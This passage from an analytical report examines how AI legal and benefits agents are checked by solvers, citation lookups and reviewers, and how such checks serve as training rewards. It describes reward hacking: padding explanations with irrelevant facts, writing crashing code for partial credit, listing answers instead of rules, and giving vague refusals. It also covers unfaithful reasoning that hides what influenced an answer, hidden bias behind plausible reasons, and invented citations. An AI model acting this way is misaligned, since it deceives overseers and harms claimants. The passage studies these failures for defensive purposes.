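Criminal sentencing is a harder test, since the law usually allows a range of outcomes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, built a system for Chinese criminal cases that they call L4M and others call L4L. Two agents read the same case, one instructed to seek a conviction and the other an acquittal. Each lists the facts and proposes which articles of the criminal code apply. Another model translates both lists into formal statements for a solver, which removes any article whose conditions the facts don't meet.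 If the statements conflict, the solver returns the conflicting ones (the core), and the agent responsible revises its list, up to three times. A "judge" model then writes the verdict.

In one case, a repeat offender sold two grams of methamphetamine and six other tablets for 1,000 yuan. For drug trafficking, the system tries the penalty clauses from harshest to mildest and stops at the first one consistent with the facts. The amount was too small for the two harshest clauses, and nothing in the file counted as the "serious circumstance" that the third requires. That left a maximum of three years. The judge model gave a sentence of two years, and the real court had given 14 months. The solver could not rank the two sentences, because both were within the range.

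Trying the harshest clause first is risky if a fact is missing. A solver can give an unknown quantity any value, so a file that omitted the weight of the drugs would be consistent with the clause for large amounts, which allows life imprisonment or the death penalty. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving every field a default value, so whoever sets the defaults decides how a missing fact affects the defendant.

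The system was better than other models at identifying the relevant articles. It scored 0.75 on articles that define specific crimes, against 0.70 for GPT-4o. On general provisions, such as those for repeat offenders, it scored 0.35, against 0.24 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Its sentences differed from the real ones by 17.3 months on average, slightly worse than Claude's 16.0. When the researchers supplied the correct articles, the error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of any system they tested, which suggests that choosing the right law was a large part of the difficulty.

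Chen and colleagues credit the solver with much of the improvement because the average error rose to 25.3 months without it. But all three results for the version without a solver are identical to those for GPT-4o with a search tool, another system in the paper. If they are the same system, the comparison also involved removing the two opposing agents and changing the underlying model, so it can't isolate the solver's contribution. The solver also made little difference to how many sentences were legally valid by the paper's own definition. The full system reached 94.1%, compared with 94.0% for o4-mini, one of the models it uses, working alone.

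*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, a later design for criminal law that gives the solver exceptions to test alongside the articles and clauses. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes another system, SOLAR, in which the solver derives the conclusion from the rules and facts instead of checking one that an agent proposes. This guarantees that the conclusion follows from them, but it gives the solver much the same role as a rule program.

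### Checks that use less of a solver

Some designs keep the encoded rules but don't use a solver on individual cases. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each provision of a law into a small program with one condition for when the provision applies and another for when someone complies with it. The programs form a decision tree. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the case and answers a checklist of questions, and the tree calculates from the answers which provisions the organisation violated.

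The checklist splits each requirement into who must act, what they must do, when and where. In one Korean case, an agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. An ordinary language model classified the agency as compliant because it had published them. The law requires that people be able to look up such details at any time, so checking the timing separately revealed the violation.

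Kim and colleagues compared the violations the system found with the correct answers. The system's F1 score was 90.7 out of 100 on the EU's AI Act, 61.2 on the GDPR and 55.3 on Korea's privacy law. The best competing methods, using the same small model, scored 87.6, 57.8 and 43.0. The Korean result is the most informative because that test used 406 real decisions by the country's privacy regulator. The system found about 80% of the violations the regulator had found, but its F1 score implies that more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms.

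Each question on the checklist can be answered "true", "false" or "absent". Kim and colleagues count absent facts in the organisation's favour, since the regulator has to prove a violation. They admit the system can't distinguish a fact missing from the record from one that the small model failed to detect. A welfare office that borrowed the design would have to choose its own rule for absent facts, and a careless choice could again place the burden of proof on the claimant.

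GPT-5 also reviews and rewrites the code, up to ten times by default. With 14 rounds, the Korean score fell by 16 points, so more self-review doesn't necessarily improve an encoding. Kim and colleagues say this review can show only that the code is a well-formed procedure, not that it preserves the statute's meaning.

In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) use a solver only to look for contradictions between rules. Their pipeline, Policy-to-Tests, extracts rules from documents such as the AI Act and stores each with its citation. It produced 427 distinct rules for about $20. In a small trial, they used three rules from HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, to screen an assistant's answers to 60 prompts. The share of answers that a language model judged to break a rule fell from 34% to 5%. This is good evidence that screening helps, but the screening did not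 use the solver.

Searching for contradictions also can't reveal a rule the pipeline failed to extract. Human reviewers found rules in 20 passages of the AI Act, and the pipeline matched only 11. Datla and colleagues report that the pipeline sometimes drops qualifiers and blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall".

### When the translation is wrong

All of these designs depend on a language model to translate the case. If the translation is wrong, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong statements. For example, if the model failed to convert the San Diego man's two-week income into a monthly figure, even a solver with a complete set of rules would prove that he was eligible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation "may contain errors". It advises customers to describe every variable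 precisely, including its unit, so that the model can convert two years of service into 24 months.

As its main safeguard, Amazon has three models translate the same answer separately, and a solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, the software returns a result only if all three agree. In An and colleagues' experiment, this cut wrongful approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut the share of correct answers approved from 28% to 14.9%. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a similar method for checking a model's reasoning step by step. It translates each step twice and treats a large difference between the translations as a sign that the translation, and not necessarily the reasoning, is at fault. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) also translates each step separately and identifies the premises that step relies on, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty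 reasoning.

Another safeguard is round-trip translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a model translate a legal rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver compared the two formal versions. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with two leading models. Before repairs, the versions matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. By a separate measure, the rules that still failed after repairs had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. The method could also test the translation of an agent's claims.

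Like separate encodings of a statute, translations can agree and still share a mistake, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. This is especially likely if the vocabulary has no word for the distinction that matters. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the solver may find the claim valid. The software will probably list "fake" among the parts it couldn't translate, but a person has to read that list to catch the error.

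The Californian software has the same weakness. In the worked example, it uses one term, `GrossIncomeLimit`, for both the ordinary limit of $1,354 and the exemption's ceiling of $2,082. Even if many models produced that same translation, the solver would not detect that there were two limits. The software also uses the same model and instructions to translate the manual and the letter, so if the model mistranslated a phrase that appears in both, the two errors would match and produce no conflict.

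The claimant is often the person best placed to notice a mistranslated fact. AWS already uses fixed templates to turn formal rules into plain English, so no language model can introduce errors at that stage. An agency could do the same with the facts and print them in the letter: "We counted $2,678.41 of income a month, made up of $728.11 in pay and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit." A claimant who knew his income could check those figures without understanding any logic.

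## How is an agent checked when the norms stay in plain language?

Most law has not been encoded, so a solver cannot check an agent's reasoning against it. Instead, an agency can have the agent write out its reasoning in a fixed order and cite a source for each step. A second model or a person then reviews the draft against written criteria before the decision takes effect.

### A fixed order of reasoning

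Law students learn to order legal reasoning as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use IRAC to sort out what a judge has to get right. They think finding the rule and applying it are the hardest steps. To find the rule, a judge has to choose the right legal system, put constitutions above statutes and statutes above decrees, identify the version of the law that governed the events, and prefer a specific law to a general one. They also point out that IRAC has no step for facts. When the evidence is too thin to settle a fact, the burden of proof determines who loses, and an agent that ignores this may decide the case on a guess.

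With a step for facts added, a draft decision in the San Diego case could look like this.

| Step | What the agent writes | What it cites | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Does unemployment benefit count as income, and is the man over the limit? | His appeal | Does this cover everything he disputed? |
| Rule | It counts. The limit is $1,354, or $2,082 for an exempt household | State manual; 7 CFR 273.9(a); state letter of 22 August 2014; notice I-54-19 | Do these texts exist, did they apply in June 2020, and do they support this? |
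| Facts | $900 in benefit and $336 in pay every two weeks | State payment report; county's forecast of his hours | Do the figures match the file, and is the forecast reasonable? |
| Application | His monthly income is $2,678.41, which is over both limits | The rules and facts above | Is the arithmetic right, and did the agent consider every exception? |
| Conclusion | He is not eligible | The steps above | Does it follow? |

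This layout lets a reviewer reject one step and explain why, but it doesn't force the agent to reason in that order. The agent could decide to refuse first and fill in the table afterwards.

The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to review an agent's work. The agent can reread its own draft for contradictions and missing evidence, other agents can cross-examine the draft, and a person can make the final decision.

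### Does the cited source exist?

The best records of invented sources come from courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has logged 2,334 cases involving fake citations or other material made up by AI. He counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. Both can be right, because 2026 has had many more cases than earlier years, but the number has fallen during the year. Both counts include only the inventions that somebody noticed.

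In tests of the models themselves, citation errors have not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented or garbled around 25% of them. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

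Giving a model a search tool usually improves its answers. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, and 27 scored higher with a search tool than from memory, while six scored lower. Models also invent some types of source more often than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and other models invented 66.9% of the precedents they cited but only 14.8% of the laws.

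Looking up a citation in a database cannot always show whether the source exists, because the database may be incomplete. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in this database could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 looked elsewhere more often and flagged 25.0%.

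An incomplete database can also distort a measurement. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written texts against two versions of a national register of law, built ten weeks apart. The share of citations that appeared to be invented fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed. An agency needs to know what its database leaves out before it blocks every citation it can't find. For example, a database of court rulings would not contain California's letter on the 200% limit.

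### Was it in force on the date?

A Thai woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section then in force listed the relatives who could inherit and left out siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the case to a model twice, once with the old text and once with the current text. The model agreed with the court under the old text and awarded the sister the money under the current one.

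A check of section numbers would not catch this mistake, because the section has the same number in both versions. Of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, 50.7% cite law that has since changed. They gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) the current text of amended sections instead of the text in force at the time, and the average score fell by 0.25 points out of 10. The drop was 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and there was no drop where it had changed only the wording. The version of the law decided the sister's case, even though these average drops seem small.

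*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports a much larger effect in French tax law, where the standard corporate rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and is now 25%. The researchers asked eleven models 209 questions about the law on particular dates. The models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% when they searched only current law, and 98.3% when they could search every dated version. The two low scores are partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers kept only those that no model had answered from memory, and the current text doesn't contain the answer to 208 of the 209. The high score is more informative because it shows that models can apply an old text once they have it. However, finding the right article was fairly easy, since most of the questions named it.

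General web search is a weaker remedy. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions about superseded German law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, which only became lawful that August. The table shows how often two models reached the right outcome on 113 such questions. The last column gives the results for the better of two methods that retrieved only provisions valid on the date in the question.

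| Model | From memory | Web search | Search limited by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |

With web search, the models did significantly better on recent law than on older law. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring current texts.

Limiting a search by date works only if the agent picks the right date. A benefits file contains several dates, such as when the person applied, when they earned the money and when the county decided. The law at the time of the relevant events usually governs, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes that courts sometimes apply newer provisions to earlier events, for instance to fill a gap or better protect someone's rights. The transitional provision for small Korean companies could mislead an agent in a similar way.

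### Which official acts stand behind the text?

De Martim argues that a system should name the official acts that gave a text its legal force, or report that it can't. His clearest example is the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution. The words have not changed since 1988, but the supreme court has repeatedly changed what they mean for someone who has lost a first appeal. In 1991 it held that such a person could go to prison. In 2009 it required a final judgment first, in 2016 it reversed itself, and in 2019 it returned to the 2009 position. An agent that quoted the correct text for any of those years without listing the rulings could still be wrong about who could be imprisoned.

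The same demand would help with the British and Australian failures. After June 2020, an agent applying regulation 54 of the Universal Credit rules would have had to cite the *Johnson* ruling as well. An agent that averaged annual income, as Robodebt did, would have had no act to cite.

de Martim proposes ways to test for this but does not measure how existing systems perform. One of his test questions is whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added the right in 2000.

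The necessary records are hard to keep because a new document may replace only part of an old one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of models as reviewers, uses a dated list of which documents replaced which. That is enough to catch a superseded document, but California's 2015 correction changed only parts of the 2014 letter. A reviewer with only such a list would either accept the letter's faulty table or reject the still-valid 200% limit along with it.

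### Does the source support the claim?

In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware case complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. That side's lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking its citations and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. The new brief might have passed a check for fake cases and quotations, even though it still misstated the law.

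To test how well AI reviewers catch such errors, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted mistakes in extracts from real briefs and added false model-written summaries of cases. An agent using GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings. It caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. It also raised many false alarms, since only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted mistake. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the mistakes. The agents also found more than ten genuine typos in the original briefs, which lawyers had written before 2022.

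If the work contained few mistakes, an even larger share of the flags would be false. A caseworker who found that most flags were false would probably start to ignore them.

Source checks also miss whatever the draft leaves out. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they could have fought or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Similarly, a benefits agent could cite the $1,354 limit alone to refuse a woman who earns $1,800 a month and has received California's family-planning brochure. The limit would be real, in force and accurately described, but the decision would be wrong because she is exempt from it. The reviewer has to search for exceptions independently to catch this. Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case, but few people claiming food assistance have one.

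### Can a model do the reviewing?

Prior and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade answers on four criteria: the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. A legal expert independently graded 192 of the same answers. Agreement between Gemini and the expert was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was only 0.55 on whether the answer cited the right provisions. Gemini also had a correct answer to compare with, which a reviewer of a new case would not have.

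Grading the reasoning separately exposed flaws that a check of outcomes alone would have missed. On 115 questions about law that had changed after its training, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome from memory on 46 (40%), but none of its answers got full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so it could have been right by luck.

Cymbler and colleagues graded answers with ordinary software that checked for the right article and number. They ruled out using a model as the grader because one that has learned the current tax rate may accept it as the correct answer for 2018. An agency could similarly use software to check whether a source exists, whether a quotation is exact and which version was in force, and leave a model or person to judge whether the source supports the claim.

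### Does the reading survive a reworded question?

Some American judges have asked chatbots what legal words mean. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and Judge Joshua Deahl asked whether being shut in a hot car for more than an hour would harm a dog. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes both cases.

A simple way to test such a reading is to ask the same question in different words. If a park bans vehicles, a model that answers "yes" to "Does the ban cover an ambulance?" should answer "no" to "May an ambulance enter despite the ban?" Models often fail such tests. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which asks models yes-or-no questions about interpretation, cites evidence that their answers are highly sensitive to phrasing. Jonathan Choi reached the same conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025).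 In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

An agency could ask a model each question in several forms and refer the case to a person if the answers conflict. But consistent answers can also mislead. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that a judge who asks a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes the word has only one. The eight models that split evenly over law enforcement in the EU's AI Act might each give the same answer however the question is worded, so anyone who asked only one of them would not learn that the point is disputed.

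### Models in the judge's seat

Judges differ from models in what sways them. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was also true of law students. The judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, and they called it a "formalist judge".

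Newer models seem to be at least as formalist as earlier ones. A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a problem about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges in an earlier experiment did so only about half the time.

Whether this is a strength depends on the job. An official applying the CalFresh income limit should not be moved by how likeable the applicant is. But a strict reading of regulation 54 was also what cost Danielle Johnson part of her benefit. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to replicate all of it. Posner still thought in April 2026 that models were unlikely to replace judges any time soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human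 Ones?*

### Borrowing the canons

Courts keep interpretation consistent partly through canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Under one canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it, so a ban on "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably doesn't include a pram. Kolt and colleagues suggest that canons could also help models apply the principles companies write for them, which can be as vague as statutes.

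*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested this idea by having a panel of models judge whether responses in 5,000 scenarios, drawn from real chatbot conversations, complied with written rules. Rewriting the rules that caused disagreement, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute, made the models agree more often. So did telling the models how to interpret the rules, as canons do for judges.

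More agreement makes decisions more predictable but doesn't show that the shared reading is right. The choice of canon can also determine the result. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn listed pairs of canons that support opposite readings, and lawyers still cite his list. If an agency tells its agent which canons to use, it has made a legal choice that someone should be able to challenge.

### The AI arbitrator

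The American Arbitration Association put several of these checks into practice in November 2025, when it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The AI arbitrator handles cases that the parties argue entirely in documents, so nobody has to judge a witness's credibility in person.

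Both sides first submit their claims and evidence. The system summarises each side's position, and the parties can correct the summary. The system then analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft, makes any necessary changes and issues the final award.

Letting the parties correct the summary is the best feature of this design. The people who know the facts can fix a misunderstanding before any reasoning depends on it, much as the man in San Diego could have checked a printed list of his income. The human review is harder to assess. If arbitrators rarely change the drafts, the drafts may be good, or the arbitrators may be deferring to them. One test would be to have some arbitrators decide a sample of cases before seeing the draft, then compare the results.

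The review matters more in arbitration because American courts rarely overturn an award for a mistake of law. A benefits claimant usually has more rights of appeal but never agreed to let the agency decide.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

All these checks examine what the agent wrote. Faithful reasons reflect what led a model to its answer, but a model can also write reasons that are merely plausible. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that if the stated reasons are not the real ones, a person challenging a decision may spend the whole appeal attacking a factor that barely affected the outcome. They mention a Brazilian system, INACIA, that sorts cases by whether they are "grounded in law" and then gives reasons for its choice. A person reading those reasons can't tell whether they produced the classification or came afterwards.

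Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting an influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so even a detailed explanation may omit what influenced the answer.

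In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model usually did not mention hints when given them, so a good score on one test of faithfulness is little evidence of a good score on another.

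### Do the real reasons matter if the stated ones are good?

Many lawyers would reply that courts don't ask this of human judges. An appeal court reads the judgment and decides whether the reasons justify the outcome. The decision stands if the facts and law support it, even if the judge started with a hunch or disliked one of the parties. This kind of review can uphold decisions that were strongly influenced by something the written reasons leave out. In the original war crimes experiment, Spamann and Klöhn reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) that the defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention character.

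The reply works when the law allows only one answer. The man in San Diego was over both income limits, so the refusal was correct whatever prompted it, even if the agent was prejudiced against him.

Checking each decision separately fails when the law allows more than one answer. Suppose two people living alone have both received the brochure, and each earned $2,350 in one month and $1,950 in the next. The county must estimate the income each "reasonably anticipates". Using the latest month gives $1,950, which is under the $2,082 ceiling, while averaging the two months gives $2,150, which is over. If both methods are defensible, an agent with a hidden bias against one neighbourhood could use the latest month for the first person and the average for the second. In its letters, it would tell the first that recent pay is the best guide to future pay, and the second that a single month can be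 unusual. Each letter would pass every check in this chapter, and an appeal judge who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

Courts sometimes check whether a stated reason is the real one. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), American prosecutors who appear to be removing jurors because of their race have had to give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge has to decide whether it is genuine. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court found that the prosecutors' reasons were not genuine. The prosecutors' notes had marked the Black jurors, and some of the reasons applied equally to white jurors they had accepted.

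An agent's hidden bias is in one way easier to expose than a person's, because the agency can run the same case again. It could change only the second applicant's address and see whether the agent still averages the two months. It would need to do this several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance. This test can find only the influences somebody thinks to look for, so changing the address would not show that the agent was reacting to the name of the applicant's employer. Comparing many decisions can reveal a wider pattern if the agency has kept the right records.

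The agency can also reduce the room for bias by deciding in advance which months count and when an official may make an exception. The agent would then have to use the same method for both applicants or cite an exception that a reviewer could check.

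## Can these checks be used to train models?

A developer can use a norm check to block bad drafts, and can also use its verdicts to train the agent to write fewer of them.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. Suppose the model drafts four decisions in one CalFresh case, and the checker scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes drafts like the first two more likely and drafts like the other two less likely. If all four drafts had the same score, the model would learn nothing from the case.

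### Training on encoded law

Heydari and Leowald propose training a model this way to translate law into code. Their formal language extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and more date arithmetic. The checker, which they call a kernel, is a small program that contains no language model. It checks that the code is well formed, looks for gaps and conflicts between rules, and uses a solver to test conditions such as "nobody owes a negative amount of tax". A translation gets full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of test cases from legal commentaries and worked examples, partial marks if it is well formed but fails the tests, and no marks if it is not well formed. When some of the model's attempts at a provision pass and others fail, legal experts make corrections, which become new training material.

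The design offers two levels of guarantee. For determinate rules, the kernel guarantees that the result follows from the encoded rules. One of Heydari and Leowald's examples is the German law on deadlines. If a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on 31 January 2026, the period would end on 28 February, because February has no 31st. But 28 February is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. The kernel would prove, for every possible date, that the deadline never falls before the letter arrives and that the weekend rule never moves the deadline earlier.

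Both statements would also be true of a program that ended every period a day early, which is an easy mistake to make. Heydari and Leowald themselves summarize the law as ending a period on the day corresponding to the one before the trigger. That is right for periods that start on a named date, but a day early for those that start with an event, such as the arrival of a letter. The January example would not expose the error, because February has neither a 30th nor a 31st. A letter that arrived on 10 March would expose it, because the program would give 9 April instead of 10 April. How useful the reward is therefore depends on which test cases people have written.

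For contested questions, the kernel guarantees only that the argument is complete and its steps fit together. The US Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between states. Heydari and Leowald's version of the test for whether an activity affects that trade enough for Congress to regulate it has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The model has to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and write a justification. The kernel confirms that all five factors are present, in the right order and consistent with each other. It can't check whether the justifications are good, so training on its verdicts alone would not improve them.

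Heydari and Leowald call their reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a model can't earn it with a program that the kernel hasn't certified. But they acknowledge that a certified program can still encode the wrong rule. They also say they have not compared their design with existing systems, so its benefits are still a prediction.

### What happened in a real training run

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) used a simpler reward to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. The model wrote Prolog programs for problems in US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. It first imitated correct programs, then learned from pairs of good and bad ones, and finally went through reinforcement learning. The table shows its scores out of 100 on the hardest problems, with example programs in the prompt. The first two columns give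 the percentage of correct answers, and the others give F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers.

| Stage | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Claims about tax | Immigration appeals | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3 | 15.9 | 29.1 | 10.3 | 35.1 |
| Imitation | 1.3 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Good and bad pairs | 4.1 | 58.0 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 43.0 |

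Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, which added 11 points on claims about tax and little elsewhere. There were only 30 hard claims about tax, so that gain could be due to chance. Han and colleagues' system got all 51 held-out tax returns right, so the low scores on tax amounts don't show that models can't encode tax law. Their system used sample returns to repair the programs instead of training the model on them.

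The reward had two weaknesses. A program earned the full point for printing the right answer even if it didn't encode the statute, so a program that only printed "yes" would earn it whenever the answer was yes. A program that crashed could earn up to 0.2 for using the same vocabulary as the reference program, while one that ran and gave a wrong answer earned nothing. On a problem it couldn't solve, the model could therefore score higher by writing code that didn't run.

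One remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a system that gives separate rewards for the final answer and for proofs that a computer can check. The system does not verify every step the model writes in ordinary language.

### Training on written principles

Developers more often train models on principles in plain language. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2024) introduced an influential method. The model first learns from examples in which the reasoning cites and applies the company's safety rules. During reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers using the relevant rules. OpenAI hid the first model's reasoning from the second at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the first model to write deceptive reasoning.

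*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) compares models trained on written principles to judges, since both must apply general language to situations its drafters did not foresee. But the principles usually come from a company. According to Kolt and colleagues, the main developers use feedback from people and other models to compare outputs with a specification, then refine the model to fit it better. These specifications have become longer and more detailed, and some explicitly require the model to comply with the law. Companies do not publish detailed information about the role of law in training, and many of the scoring models are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward depends on applying a statute correctly.

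*Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a similar method for legal questions, in which a model scores answers for logical consistency, legal validity and the accuracy of the provisions they cite. The method can cover law that nobody has encoded, but model graders are easy to mislead. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that in mathematics, even simple patterns in an answer could severely undermine such graders.

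### Reasons that no rule contradicts

The main danger is that a model learns to satisfy the checker without learning to follow the law. For example, an agent drafts four decisions on the CalFresh application of the woman who lives alone on $1,200 a month. A consistency test gives a point to any draft that contradicts neither the rules nor her file.

| Draft decision | Contradiction | Score | Difference from average |
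|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, because her income is below the limit | None | 1 | +0.25 |
| Refused, because she owns a bicycle | None | 1 | +0.25 |
| Refused, because "her circumstances do not support the claim" | None | 1 | +0.25 |
| Refused, because her income is $2,200 | Her file shows $1,200 | 0 | −0.75 |

Training on these scores would push the model towards the bicycle draft as strongly as towards the correct approval. It would discourage only the last draft, whose reason was specific enough for the checker to disprove. Over many cases, the model would learn to give vague reasons, because they are the least likely to contradict a rule.

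The result could be worse if the encoded rules only disqualify people, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everyone in vague terms.

An entailment test accepts a decision only if it follows necessarily from the law and the facts, so it would reject the bicycle. But a model can exploit this kind of test too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests to use tools. Each decision depends on up to ten facts, such as the user's role and earlier violations. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which facts matter in each case.

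The researchers trained a small model to explain these decisions and rewarded it for citing enough facts to force the outcome. Adding irrelevant facts never makes a sufficient explanation insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one late example, it cited eight facts when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94, while an exact measure of whether it cited the right facts fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When the researchers trained the model on the exact measure instead, that score rose to 0.87. A third reward covered only the decision, not the reasons. Almost every answer received full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

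Padding did some damage in all ten of the researchers' repeat runs, though the amount varied a lot. (The exact measure shows whether the cited facts matter under the rules. It doesn't show whether they led the model to its answer, so it can't establish that the reasons are faithful.)

Padding a benefits letter with unneeded facts would make a refusal harder to challenge. If the county listed the San Diego man's age, address, employer, pay and unemployment benefit, these facts together would entail the refusal, but he would struggle to see which to dispute. A solver could detect the padding by removing one fact at a time and checking whether the refusal still followed.

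### Listing the answers

A model that writes rules can take a different shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models puzzles about trains, some heading east and others west. The models had to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether each train was labelled correctly.

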